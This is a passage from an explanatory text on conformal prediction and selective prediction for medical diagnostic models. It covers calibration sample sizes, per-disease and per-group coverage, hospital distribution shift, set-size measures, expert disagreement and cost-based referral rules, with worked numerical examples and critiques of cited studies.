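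With ten calibration cases and α at 0.10, the threshold is the largest score. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten random numbers are below 0.85, which has a probability of 0.85^10, or 19.7%. Kladny and colleagues got almost the same result with real images. They trained a model to recognise nine types of tissue in microscope images of the colon, calibrated it on many separate small sets and measured the coverage that each one gave. With ten images per set, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. The Beta distribution gives these probabilities for other sizes:

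| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 19.7% |
| 19 | 90.0% | 19.8% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 11.2% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | under 0.01% |

The skin clinic's 19 cases are no safer than ten by this measure, because rounding up k gives the smaller set a higher average coverage. With 50 cases, about one clinic in nine would still fall below 85%. Kladny and colleagues report that the shortfall disappeared only at 200 images. Given the 1.5% in the table, it had probably become rare, and a long enough series would still include a few sets that fall short.

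The standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is roughly √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the target error rate, so halving the spread takes about four times as many cases. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using around 1,000 cases, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92% for a 90% target. When scores can tie, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that the Beta distribution still gives a conservative lower bound on coverage.

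Kladny and colleagues recommend a less familiar guarantee that applies to a single calibration set. The chance that coverage falls below 1 − α − ε is at most

P(B ≤ ⌊α(n + 1) − 1⌋),

where the brackets mean rounding down and B is the number of successes in n trials, each with probability α + ε. For α = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, this formula gives the last column of the table. They consider the guarantee useful only with very large calibration sets, which seems too pessimistic. With 200 cases, a clinic can be 98.5% sure of at least 85% coverage, and many clinics could collect 200 labelled cases of a common complaint. Collecting 200 cases of a rare cancer is much harder.

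A clinic with fewer cases can be more certain of reaching its coverage target if it sets a higher threshold. With 50 cases, the usual rule sets the threshold at the 46th smallest score. Using the 49th instead gives a 96.6% chance that coverage is at least 90%, but average coverage rises to 96.1%, so the sets are larger than a 90% target requires. With 28 cases or fewer, the clinic cannot be 95% sure of reaching 90%, even if it uses the largest score.

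All these figures describe coverage over an unlimited number of patients. If a clinic checks its coverage on 100 patients, its estimate has a sampling error with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an observed 86% is weak evidence that true coverage is below 90%.

### Each disease

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have melanoma. Software that never lists melanoma omits the correct diagnosis for all 50, but it still reaches 90% coverage if it lists the correct diagnosis for 900 of the other 950.

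Less extreme versions of this happen in practice. Mehrtens and colleagues trained five networks on a public collection of seven skin conditions and calibrated them on 500 images, using the APS score. Overall coverage met the target, but it was above the target for moles, the most common condition, and below it for all the others, including melanoma.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. The study used first-day records of 106,488 intensive care patients at 82 hospitals to predict who would die in hospital. One of its models, an ensemble of decision trees, had overall coverage of 89.5%, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had a prediction set that included death. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the sets could miss most of the deaths and still be close to the 90% target.

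When You and colleagues multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated, coverage of deaths rose to 59.3%. When they divided the odds by four, it fell to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, and the ranking of patients from lowest to highest risk did not change. A hospital that monitored only overall coverage and ranking accuracy would have rated the original model and both altered versions as equally good.

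*Class-conditional coverage* is the coverage among patients who have a given disease. To guarantee it, developers give each diagnosis its own threshold, computed only from calibration cases with that diagnosis. Statisticians call this *Mondrian* calibration, after the painter's grids. For a new patient, the software checks each possible diagnosis against its own threshold, so it doesn't need to know which disease the patient has.

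Suppose the skin clinic collects 19 confirmed melanomas and the 18th smallest of their scores is 0.95. A patient's set then includes melanoma whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.05. The clear case from the earlier table, with 0.90 for a mole and 0.06 for melanoma, now gets the set "mole, melanoma". The same rank argument applies, but only among melanoma patients, so a new melanoma patient's set has at least a 90% chance of including melanoma, averaged over calibration sets.

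The guarantee requires enough labeled cases of each condition. If 5% of patients have melanoma, the clinic has to label about 380 patients to find 19 melanomas, and 4,000 to find 200. Even large public collections have too few cases of rarer conditions. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) used 23,254 images from the ISIC 2019 collection, of which 239 show dermatofibroma, a harmless lump in the skin. They set aside 1,488 images for calibration, which would include about 15 dermatofibromas if sampled proportionally. With 15 cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the worst score, so one odd image could put dermatofibroma on nearly every patient's list.

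Separate calibration also tends to make prediction sets larger and therefore less precise. In a study by You and colleagues, calibrating separately for each combination of predicted risk and outcome raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then got a set containing both death and survival.

Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a hospital with that many labelled cases should use them to train a better classifier instead. Perhaps it should for common, harmless conditions, but for melanoma it needs to hold out a reasonable number of cases anyway to tell whether the better classifier still misses cancers.

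### Each group of patients

The same method works for groups that the software can recognise before anyone knows the diagnosis, such as age bands, sexes or hospitals. Developers compute a threshold from each group's calibration cases and apply it to new patients from that group, which gives *group-conditional coverage*. Mehrtens and colleagues illustrate why this matters with invented numbers for a clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Sets with 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for black patients would still have 90.5% coverage overall.

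Coverage for each disease doesn't guarantee coverage for each patient group, or vice versa. The software that covered only 16.1% of deaths already used separate thresholds for patients with and without a certain measurement on record. When You et al. instead used one threshold for death and one for survival, coverage in those two patient groups was no closer to the target than with a single threshold for everyone.

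Guaranteeing coverage for several groups doesn't guarantee it where the groups overlap. Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women. If coverage is 100% for younger men and older women and 80% for older men and younger women, it is exactly 90% for each sex and for each age band. Calibrating every combination separately would address this, but it requires many more cases. Seven diagnoses, two sexes and three age bands make 42 combinations. With a 90% target, each combination needs at least nine cases for a finite threshold, or 378 in total even if the cases are spread evenly. At 200 cases each, the clinic would need 8,400.

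Some newer methods handle overlapping groups in a single calculation. You et al. tested one that takes account of each patient's predicted risk and how much of the record is missing. They checked coverage for patients with and without each measurement, using about a hundred measurements in most runs. With the newer method, coverage in the worst of these groups was 5.5 percentage points from the target on average, compared with 12.5 for the thresholds based on one measurement. But the newer method did slightly worse on the two groups that those thresholds were designed for (3.6 points against 3.1).

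Bhattacharyya and colleagues used conformal prediction to test a skin lesion model for fairness by age, sex and ethnicity. They aimed for 80% coverage, and overall coverage was almost exactly that. For each group, they report how often the true label was one of the two most probable labels in the set. In ISIC 2019, whose patients are mostly white, this share was between 80% and 100% for both sexes and all age bands. In a collection of Asian patients from the Asan Medical Centre, it was around 70% to 90%.

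These figures don't show whether the groups had equal coverage. By the stated definition, every image that counts towards the share has its true label in the set, so each group's coverage must be at least as high as its share. If nearly all the ISIC groups were above 80%, overall coverage should have been clearly above 80% too, but it was almost exactly on target. Perhaps the calculation used the model's two most probable labels whether or not they were in the set. The comparison by ethnicity is even weaker, because the two collections come from different hospitals and cover different lists of conditions, eight in one and 12 in the other. Reporting the coverage and number of patients for each group would have been a more direct test.

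The abstract also says that conformal analysis provides "an uncertainty score for each individual". Eight months earlier, Chakraborti had co-written the review that called the frameworks for personal uncertainty incomplete, so the misreading is evidently hard to get rid of.

### A new hospital

When software moves to another hospital, the new patients may not be exchangeable with the calibration patients. This *distribution shift* can take two simple forms. In *covariate shift*, the mix of findings changes, perhaps because the new hospital sees more older people, but patients with the same findings still have the same chance of each disease. In *label shift*, the diseases become more or less common, but patients with a given disease still have the same mix of findings.

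Label shift is easy to overlook because the photographs may look familiar. Suppose a model's sets cover 52% of melanomas and 92% of everything else. At a clinic where 5% of patients have melanoma, overall coverage is 90%. At a cancer centre where 30% have it, the same sets cover only 80% of patients. Class-conditional thresholds protect against this shift, because if coverage is at least 90% for every disease, it is at least 90% for any mixture of them.

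Mehrtens and colleagues tested both problems with a model that classified microscope images of tissue as tumour or normal. They trained it on images from three of five clinics. Coverage met the target on other images from those clinics but fell below it on images from the remaining two. It also fell when they kept the original clinics and changed only the proportion of tumour images. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the two new clinics restored coverage there.

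This is encouraging, but it probably makes recalibration look easier than it is. The collection consists of 50 slides cut into small squares, so the 1,000 calibration squares and the test squares probably came from many of the same slides. A hospital needs coverage for new patients, whose slides were not used in calibration, and 1,000 squares from a few slides are much weaker evidence of that coverage than data from 1,000 patients would be.

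Developers who lack labelled cases from the new hospital can reweight the old ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Candès and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration case by how common the patient's characteristics are in the new population divided by how common they were in the old one. If half the calibration patients are over 60 but three quarters of the new hospital's patients are, each older patient gets a weight of 1.5 and each younger one a weight of 0.5. The threshold is the score at which the running total of weights, added from the lowest score up, reaches 90% of the total weight, including the new patient's.

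The weights help only if the chance of each disease given the findings is the same in both places, and developers can't check this from unlabelled photographs from the new hospital. They also have to know the weights or estimate them well, which is feasible for age bands but difficult for photographs, because almost every image is unique. If the new hospital treats children and the old one treated only adults, there are no calibration cases from children to weight up. For label shift, developers can weight cases by how common each disease is. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest taking those proportions from the new hospital's records of past years. This works if each disease looks the same at both hospitals, but a different camera or slide scanner can easily change how it looks.

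*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a 2026 study of pancreatic cancer, applied four conformal methods to a new group of patients, with a coverage target of 95%. Actual coverage ranged from 78% to 85%. Separate thresholds for each subtype reached 84.7%, with or without weighting to correct for covariate shift. Most patients got a set with exactly one subtype, which looked precise, so clinicians could not tell from the size of the sets that they missed the true subtype at least three times as often as planned.

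Patterns of missing data can also shift between hospitals. One hospital may measure lactate in almost every intensive care patient and another only in those who look very ill, so a missing value means different things in the two places. You et al. looked for the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals and set separate thresholds for patients with and without it. They chose the measurement using data from hospitals not used for training, calibration or testing, because choosing it from the calibration outcomes would have broken the coverage guarantee.

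They measured success by the worst-group gap, the distance between coverage and 90% in whichever of the two groups is further off. Separate thresholds reduced this gap for every model when they pooled patients from all the test hospitals, but most of the benefit disappeared when they calculated the gap within each hospital and averaged the results. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Model | Gap with one threshold, pooled | Gap with separate thresholds, pooled | Reduction, pooled | Average reduction within hospitals |
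|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| Decision trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 | −0.23 |
| Neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.04 |

This is partly because errors cancel out in pooled data. If a group's coverage is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is 90%. Cancellation accounts for most of the lost benefit for logistic regression and the neural network. For the decision trees, the loss came mainly from pooling, which gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common. Chance could explain the negative result for the trees, so it isn't firm evidence of harm. None of the three reductions within hospitals is clearly different from zero after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

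A supplier's coverage figure from many hospitals is therefore a poor guide to any one of them, and each hospital needs to check coverage on its own patients. The results may be reassuring. A reader who works with health insurance claims commented under Hullman's post that coverage had stayed good through the Covid pandemic, contrary to expectation, and suggested treating a fall in coverage as a warning that the data have changed. This is only an anecdote, and mostly about predicted costs, but the suggestion is sensible where the true outcome becomes known for everyone, as it does with insurance bills. In a skin clinic, the patients with a confirmed diagnosis are mainly those who had a biopsy. If the software wrongly leaves melanoma off a man's list and the GP sends him home, his case may not enter the check until the cancer has grown.

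## Set size: when a set is too broad to use and when it is too narrow to trust

Any model can reach 90% coverage if its lists are long enough. To judge whether the skin clinic's software is useful, we also need to know how long its lists are and which ones are wrong. Researchers have several measures for this, but a poor system can score well on almost any single measure.

### What each measure can hide

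*Mean set size* is the average number of diagnoses listed per patient. Suppose two systems for the clinic's four diagnoses each include the correct one for 270 of 300 patients, which is 90% coverage. The first lists two diagnoses for every patient. The second lists one diagnosis for 200 patients and all four for the other 100. Both have a mean set size of two. But a set of all four always contains the correct diagnosis, so the second system's 30 errors all fall among the 200 patients given a single diagnosis, and 15% of those diagnoses are wrong.

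Empty sets also distort the mean, because they pull it down while always missing the true diagnosis. *Beyond Heuristics*, which evaluates models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure, therefore reports the *share of singletons* instead. It mistakenly describes a singleton as a commitment to one class "with the required coverage guarantee". Singletons can be wrong much more often than α. The share of singletons also depends on how developers handle empty sets. It rises if they add the most likely diagnosis to each empty set, but not if they add every diagnosis.

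The *share of full sets* is the fraction of cases in which the prediction set includes every possible diagnosis. With seven possible diagnoses, this measure doesn't count sets of six, which are almost as useless as full ones.

*Singleton accuracy* is the share of singletons that contain the true diagnosis. It comes closest to what a GP wants to know when she sees a single diagnosis on the screen. But it can make a model look better than it is if the model gives singletons mainly to easy cases of a common condition. If 95% of the patients with a singleton have moles, a model that answers "mole" for all of them has a singleton accuracy of 95% and finds none of the melanomas.

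*Coverage by set size* extends this to longer lists. Researchers group patients by the number of diagnoses in their sets, calculate coverage in each group and often report only the lowest figure. The figure is unreliable for a set size that occurs only a few times, and none of the figures show which diseases the sets miss.

*Decision cost* takes harm into account. Researchers assign a number to each outcome, perhaps 10 for a missed disease and 1 for a false alarm, and average these numbers over patients. The choice of numbers can change which system ranks best.

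With only two possible diagnoses, singleton accuracy follows from the other figures, because every error that isn't an empty set has to be a wrong singleton. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn this into a formula:

singleton error = (α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

The proof covers a version of conformal prediction that receives each patient's true label before predicting the next patient's. With a single calibration set, the actual miscoverage can differ from α, and the singleton error shifts with it. A clinic can still use the formula to estimate the error rate of its singletons from set sizes alone, before confirming any diagnoses, provided the new patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients. With three or more possible diagnoses, some errors occur in sets of intermediate size, so the formula gives an upper limit on the singleton error rate.

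### Preterm birth: sets that are too broad and too narrow

Adetunji (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, tried to predict preterm birth from the electrical activity of the uterus, recorded by electrodes on the abdomen. The data were 300 recordings from a hospital in Ljubljana, and 38 of the pregnancies ended before 37 weeks. Earlier studies had reported models that ranked a preterm pregnancy above a term one in 80% to 97% of pairs, but some may have cut each recording into segments and used segments from the same woman in both the training and test data. Adetunji kept each recording whole, and the model ranked pairs correctly 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

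The prediction sets, with a separate threshold for each outcome and α at 0.10, nevertheless had 89.7% coverage. The set contained both outcomes for 72.7% of the recordings and one outcome for the other 27.3%. With no empty sets, the formula gives a singleton error of 0.10/0.273, or 37%, so the singletons should be right about 63% of the time. Adetunji reports 62.4%. The small difference arises because coverage was slightly under 90%, and (0.897 − 0.727)/0.273 is 0.62.

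Nearly three quarters of the women would therefore have received an uninformative set containing both early and not early birth. The others would have received a single answer that was wrong more than one time in three. Sets containing both outcomes are never wrong, so the entire 10% error allowance was left for the single answers.

Adetunji's results table gives the singleton accuracy as 4.9 times the prevalence. That compares accuracy on both outcomes with the share of preterm births alone, 12.7%. A better comparison is with the 87.3% of recordings that came from term pregnancies, because always answering "term" would be right that often. That rule would find no preterm births, but this model was hardly better. If the model could not tell the outcomes apart, a "preterm" singleton would be wrong 87.3% of the time and a "term" singleton 12.7% of the time. The reported error rate would then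 require about a third of the singletons to be "preterm". About one woman in 11 would have received a set containing only "preterm", and nearly nine in ten of those warnings would have been false.

### Parkinsonism: sets that recover a rare diagnosis

Broader sets can also include correct diagnoses that a single answer misses. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of 3,434 people in a Canadian research network. Of these, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 410 were healthy and 171 had "atypical" parkinsonism, a mixed group of mostly rarer disorders that resemble Parkinson's. About three quarters of the entries for a typical participant were blank. The researchers tested each person three times, with models trained on different parts of the data.

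One study compared the most probable diagnosis with a prediction set built from the same probabilities. The set used a separate threshold for each of three groups, with coverage targets of 95% for atypical disease and 90% for the other two.

| | Most probable diagnosis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| True label included, all records | 89.29% | 93.35% |
| Parkinson's disease | 98.63% | 93.08% |
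| Atypical parkinsonism | 10.33% | 98.05% |
| Healthy | 57.24% | 93.25% |
| Mean number of labels | 1.000 | 1.846 |
| Full sets | 0% | 13.77% |

Single answers were 89% accurate overall, compared with 83% for answering "Parkinson's disease" every time. The sets missed one in 50 people with atypical disease, while single answers missed nine in ten. However, the sets left out Parkinson's disease for 6.9% of the people who had it, up from 1.4% with single answers. The sets contained 1.846 labels on average. Bi and colleagues added the most likely label to any empty set, so every set had one, two or three labels, and the figures imply that about 29% had one, 57% had two and 14% had all three. Up to 23% of the single-label sets could be wrong, since 6.65% of all sets left out the true label.

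A rule can also cover nearly all atypical disease without being useful for detecting it. Bi and colleagues tried a broader rule that combined the sets from 21 analyses, each with its own model or assumption about the missing entries. Coverage of atypical disease rose to 100%, but 97.5% of all the combined sets included "atypical", so its presence gave a doctor almost no information. A narrower rule covered 96.7% of atypical cases, but of the 298 sets that contained only "atypical", 180 (60.4%) were wrong. Atypical disease is so rare in this cohort that the wrong sets outnumbered the correct ones even though they came from a small share of the other participants.

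Another rule added labels whenever the study's cost figures favoured a longer list. Every one of its 10,302 sets contained Parkinson's disease, so it had 100% coverage of Parkinson's, and the most favourable result a healthy person could get was "Parkinson's disease or healthy". This rule had the lowest decision cost in the comparison, 0.587. The study assigned higher costs to some errors than others, notably calling a sick person healthy, and a cost of only 0.5 to a second label. On the same scale, the single answers scored 0.706 and the prediction sets in the table 0.848. Judged by cost alone, a method that missed most atypical disease would be preferable to one that included nearly all of it. Bi and colleagues sensibly treat the cost as an extra criterion, not as evidence of clinical usefulness.

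### Which label is true when experts disagree?

In the preterm birth study, the true label depended on the date of delivery, which nobody disputes, but many medical labels are opinions. The four experts who labelled the 438 cervical images for Hagos and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.32. The researchers used the majority vote as the true label and kept only images on which at least two experts agreed. This left 5,913 of the original 7,119 images across all their data and probably kept the most contested ones out of the test.

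The standard reporting system for smears has a category for abnormal cells of unknown significance and another for cells in which high-grade change is possible but not certain. Hagos and colleagues also merged these into "low-grade" and "high-grade", which turned the experts' uncertain judgments into definite labels.

With α at 0.05, the sets contained the majority label for 89% to 98% of the images, depending on the network and the conformal method. They did worse against the full list of labels from the four experts. For the combination with the highest coverage, on average, 31% of the labels in a set were ones no expert had chosen, and the set left out 22% of the labels that at least one expert had chosen. Hagos and colleagues conclude that coverage overstates the quality of the sets and that the extra labels could mislead clinicians.

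That is a fair warning against reading a prediction set as a list of reasonable opinions, but the method doesn't guarantee such a list. Each calibration image had one label, the majority vote, so the sets are built to contain that label, not to reproduce the whole vote. Suppose four dermatologists look at a series of similar lesions, and each time three say "mole" and one says "melanoma". A model calibrated on the majority labels could output only "mole" every time and have 100% coverage, although a dermatologist picked at random would disagree with it a quarter of the time.

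*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier arguments that disagreement among experts indicates how hard a case is, and that majority voting discards this information. Genuine disagreement is also a problem for calibrated probabilities, because there is no single correct label to compare a stated probability with.

One remedy is to calibrate on the experts' votes. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction*, from *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), draws several labels at random from the votes for each calibration patient. A lesion with three votes for "mole" and one for "melanoma" counts as melanoma in about a quarter of the draws. Those draws have high nonconformity scores, which push the threshold up and put melanoma on more lists. As *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, repeated draws from the same patient are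 not exchangeable with a new patient, so the proof guarantees only 1 − 2α coverage, which is 80% when α is 0.10. Drawing one label per patient would restore the usual guarantee, but the threshold would depend more on chance.

The ordinary coverage guarantee holds for whatever label the developers calibrated on, even when the true label is ambiguous. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026), which applies the method to astronomy, states less precisely that the guarantee fails in such cases. Whether the calibration label is good enough depends on the condition. For a skin lesion, the patient's later course may show that all four experts were wrong, so their votes are only a substitute for that knowledge. If a category is defined by how cells look under a microscope, the experts' judgement may be the only standard available.

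### The cost of errors and of asking a human

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) assigns penalties to broad sets and wrong singletons. In its benchmark, the software acts on singletons and sends every other case to a human reviewer, who is assumed to be always right. The penalty is 10 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. Three of the 15 tabular datasets concern health: hospital readmission of diabetic patients, breast calcifications and thyroid disease. The others include credit card fraud, truck failures and oil spills.

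In the benchmark, too, mean set size was a poor guide to how well the sets covered the rare class. With one threshold for everyone, sets averaged 1.04 labels, close to the ideal of one, but included the rare class for only 30.5% of the cases that belonged to it. Separate thresholds raised that to 92.2% and the average set size to 1.36 labels.

Conformal sets with human review cost 0.313 per case, compared with 0.682 for choosing the likelier label and 0.510 for applying a treatment threshold of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. This comparison depends heavily on the assumptions that review costs little and reviewers make no errors. Under the same assumptions, sending every case to a reviewer without using any software would cost 0.50 per case, less than either method without review.

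Singh and colleagues also give a summary table that conflicts with their claimed saving of 39%. It lists a cost of 0.021 for their method and 0.340 for the treatment threshold. The 0.021 cannot include the reviews, because the method refers 71.9% of cases and those referrals alone would cost 0.36. Adding them brings the method's total to 0.38, which is higher than the treatment threshold's cost, so the claimed saving is hard to rely on.

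Their break-even calculation is more useful, because a hospital can apply it to its own numbers. Referral pays if a review costs less than

(cost of errors without referral − cost of errors with referral) / share of cases referred.

With the figures in the summary table, this is (0.340 − 0.021)/0.719, or 0.44. Singh and colleagues report higher limits, from 0.82 when the penalty for a missed case is 5 to 4.35 when it is 50. They also estimate that the savings disappear if reviewers are wrong 18% of the time or more. Keeping the error rate below 18% is harder than it sounds because reviewers receive the difficult cases. On skin images that five networks all misclassified, dermatologists agreed with the official labels barely more often than chance.

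### What makes sets smaller

A better model produces smaller sets at the same coverage. In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026) calibrated several networks on ImageNet's everyday photographs, with a 95% target. With the simple score, sets averaged 2.27 labels for an older network and 1.29 for a stronger one, and the share with more than one label fell from 47% to 22%. Recalibrating a model's probabilities before building the sets might also make them smaller, but the cost benchmark's results are contradictory. The text reports that one such method reduced set size for random forests from 1.42 to 1.35 labels, while the table shows an increase from 1.22 to 1.40.

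More information about each patient can also shorten the lists. In the Parkinsonism study, the lists combined from 21 analyses averaged 1.96 labels for the records with the least missing information and 2.97, almost the maximum, for those with the most. Some of that gap may reflect who was in each group, since the most complete records included no healthy people. Adding variables also does not guarantee more information. When Bi and colleagues added specialist assessments to the inputs, the average list went from 1.846 labels to 1.843, perhaps because so many of the new entries were blank. More calibration cases make the threshold steadier, but they shorten the lists noticeably only if the original calibration set was very small.

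Developers can also use coarser labels. If the skin clinic merges "mole" and "seborrhoeic keratosis" into "harmless growth", a set of mole, melanoma and keratosis becomes "harmless growth or melanoma", and the GP loses nothing she needs for her decision. But merging can hide a distinction that matters. In the cervical study, "high-grade" included squamous cell carcinoma, so a set containing only "high-grade" did not show whether the woman already had cancer.

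A different nonconformity score can increase the number of singletons without changing the model, the labels or the coverage target. The score that Wang and colleagues propose starts from the idea that the step from one diagnosis to two is the expensive one, because it is then that a human has to step in. For each patient, it looks for the list length k that minimises

I(k > 1) + λk − η × (total probability of the k likeliest diagnoses).

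Here I(k > 1) is 1 if the list has more than one diagnosis and 0 otherwise, λ is the penalty for each diagnosis, and η is the weight on including more probability. The list grows as η rises, and a diagnosis's nonconformity score is the value of η at which it joins the list. The calibration set determines the threshold in the usual way.

If λ is zero, the second diagnosis adds a penalty of 1 and later ones add none, so each patient gets either the top diagnosis or a full set. A larger λ allows sets of intermediate size. Wang and colleagues tested this on images of eight kinds of kidney cell, again with 95% coverage.

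| Score | Mean set size | Sets with more than one label |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 2.65 | 78.8% |
| RAPS | 2.84 | 84.4% |
| Singleton-optimised | 2.85 | 63.8% |
| Singleton-optimised, λ = 0 | 4.93 | 56.2% |

The new score gave many more singletons than the simple score, and its sets were slightly larger on average. Only the last row shows how often those singletons were right, because every error there must be on a singleton. In that row, 5% of all images were errors and 43.8% got singletons, so about 11% of the singletons were wrong.

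Some of the extra singletons will be for patients whose diagnosis is a close call. The two-way patient from the skin clinic has probabilities of 0.50 for a mole and 0.41 for melanoma. If λ is 0.3, adding melanoma to "mole" raises the penalty by 1.3 and the set's probability by 0.41, or 3.2 per unit of probability. For the four-way patient, going from "mole" to the full set raises the penalty by 1.9 and the probability by 0.72, or 2.6 per unit. If the threshold is 3, the four-way patient gets all four diagnoses and the two-way patient gets "mole" alone. Overall coverage still meets its target, but the score gives a missed melanoma no more weight than a missed mole.

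Raising α also shortens the lists, but only by allowing more of them to omit the correct label. The cervical study shows this clearly for one of its networks with the simple score.

| α | Coverage | Mean set size | Lowest coverage for any set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | 1.60 | 83% |
| 0.10 | 81% | 1.25 | 78% |
| 0.15 | 75% | 1.06 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 68% | 0.92 | 0% |

At an α of 0.15, a quarter of the sets miss the majority vote, although their average size of about one label makes the predictions look decisive. The zeros in the last column come from empty sets. Coverage is 6 to 12 percentage points below target throughout, possibly because high-grade changes made up 9% of the test images but only 4% of the calibration images.

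Some researchers choose a large α to get more single answers. Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026), in *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, predicted whether 27 people with advanced lung cancer would respond to treatment. They set the coverage target at 80% because 90% or 95% would have left too many patients with both answers. Adding a second type of biomarker raised the share of single answers from 78% to 89%, a difference of three patients. Yaseen and colleagues put both labels into any empty set, so only single answers can be wrong. At exactly 80% coverage, about 22% of those answers (0.20/0.89) would be wrong. Predicting a response for every patient would have been wrong for the 33% who did not respond.

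Raising α can increase the number of singletons only up to a point. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tried every value of α on a dataset of chemicals labelled as biodegradable or not. As α rose, sets containing both labels turned into singletons, but singletons also turned into empty sets. With their simple model, the share of singletons never exceeded about 40%.

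## Abstention: when a model should decline to answer

Selective prediction directly sets a rule for which patients get a single answer and which get none, whereas choosing a conformal score that yields more singletons does so only indirectly. It combines a classifier, which names a diagnosis, with a *selection function* s, which scores how doubtful each patient x's case is. The software shows the diagnosis if s(x) is no higher than a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) use tumour diagnosis to illustrate the need for such a rule, since a wrong answer does severe harm and a reliable one requires an expert.

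The GP's software in the first example answered only when the top probability reached 0.80. The developers need a reason for choosing that threshold, since they could just as easily have programmed 0.70 or 0.95.

### Chow's rule

Penalties for errors and referrals can determine when a model should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits this approach to Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong diagnosis, 1 for a referral and 0 for a correct diagnosis. If the model's top diagnosis has a chance e of being wrong, the average penalty for showing it is 10 × e. This is lower than the penalty for a referral when 10 × e < 1, so the software should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%. In general, the limit is the penalty for a referral divided by the penalty for an error.

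With these losses, the software should give the top diagnosis only if its probability is above 0.90. For the man with the dark patch, the probability of a mole is 0.55, so telling him "mole" would carry an average loss of 4.5, and the software should refer him.

The expected loss from a referral should include the specialist's own mistakes. If a referral has a loss of 1, a misdiagnosis has a loss of 10, and the dermatologist misdiagnoses 4% of referred patients, the expected loss per referral is 1 + 10 × 0.04 = 1.4. The software should then answer whenever its chance of error is below 14%.

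Errors also differ in how much harm they do. The earlier figures were 19 for a missed melanoma and 1 for a needless biopsy, and we can assign 0.5 to a referral. For a patient with a probability p of melanoma, the expected harm is 19p for reassurance and 1 − p for a biopsy. Reassurance has the lowest expected harm when p is below 2.6%, biopsy when p is above 50%, and referral in between. The earlier patient with probabilities of 0.93 for a mole and 0.05 for melanoma now gets a referral. If the harm of a referral were above 0.95, referral would never be the best choice, because even at the treatment threshold of 5% both alternatives have an expected harm of only 0.95.

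Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone. If developers raise the permitted chance of error from 4% to 5%, each patient who newly gets an answer has a 4% to 5% chance of a wrong one, so developers can estimate the number of new errors from the number of new answers. Suppose a model answers for 600 patients with a 2% chance of error and 200 with an 8% chance. The hospital should expect 12 + 16 = 28 errors, or 3.5% of the 800 answers, and it can calculate this before confirming any diagnoses.

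The rule requires accurate probabilities. If diagnoses with a stated probability of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, the rule still shows them, with an average loss of 2 each, compared with 1 for a referral. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A skin clinic whose model is overconfident about keratosis but not about moles could require a higher probability for keratosis. However, the reported experiments used remote-sensing images, and a clinic would need enough labelled cases of each disease to set the extra thresholds.

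### Answer rate and selective error in ten cases

Developers can evaluate a selection function by ranking labelled cases from most to least confident and lowering the threshold one case at a time. Each row of this invented example gives the answer rate and the selective error if the software answers for that patient and everyone ranked above them.

| Patient | Top probability | Diagnosis correct? | Answer rate | Selective error |
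|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.93 | No | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | Yes | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.84 | Yes | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.78 | Yes | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.70 | No | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.61 | Yes | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.52 | No | 100% | 30% |

Plotting selective error against answer rate gives the *risk–coverage curve*, where "coverage" means the answer rate. Selective error can fall as the answer rate rises. Here, it is lower when answering for seven patients than for four, because the fourth patient's diagnosis is wrong despite a probability of 0.93.

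The *area under the curve* summarizes it in one number. This is roughly the average of the ten selective errors, here 15.3%. If the model had ranked its three mistakes last, the average would have been 6.5%. A random order would give 30% on average, the same as the overall error rate.

The area depends on both how well the model ranks patients and how accurate its diagnoses are. A second model that is wrong for 10% of patients and ranks them at random has an expected area of 10%. This is better than the first model's 15.3%, even though the second model's confidence is useless for deciding whom to refer. The area also weights all answer rates equally, including ones that no clinic would choose.

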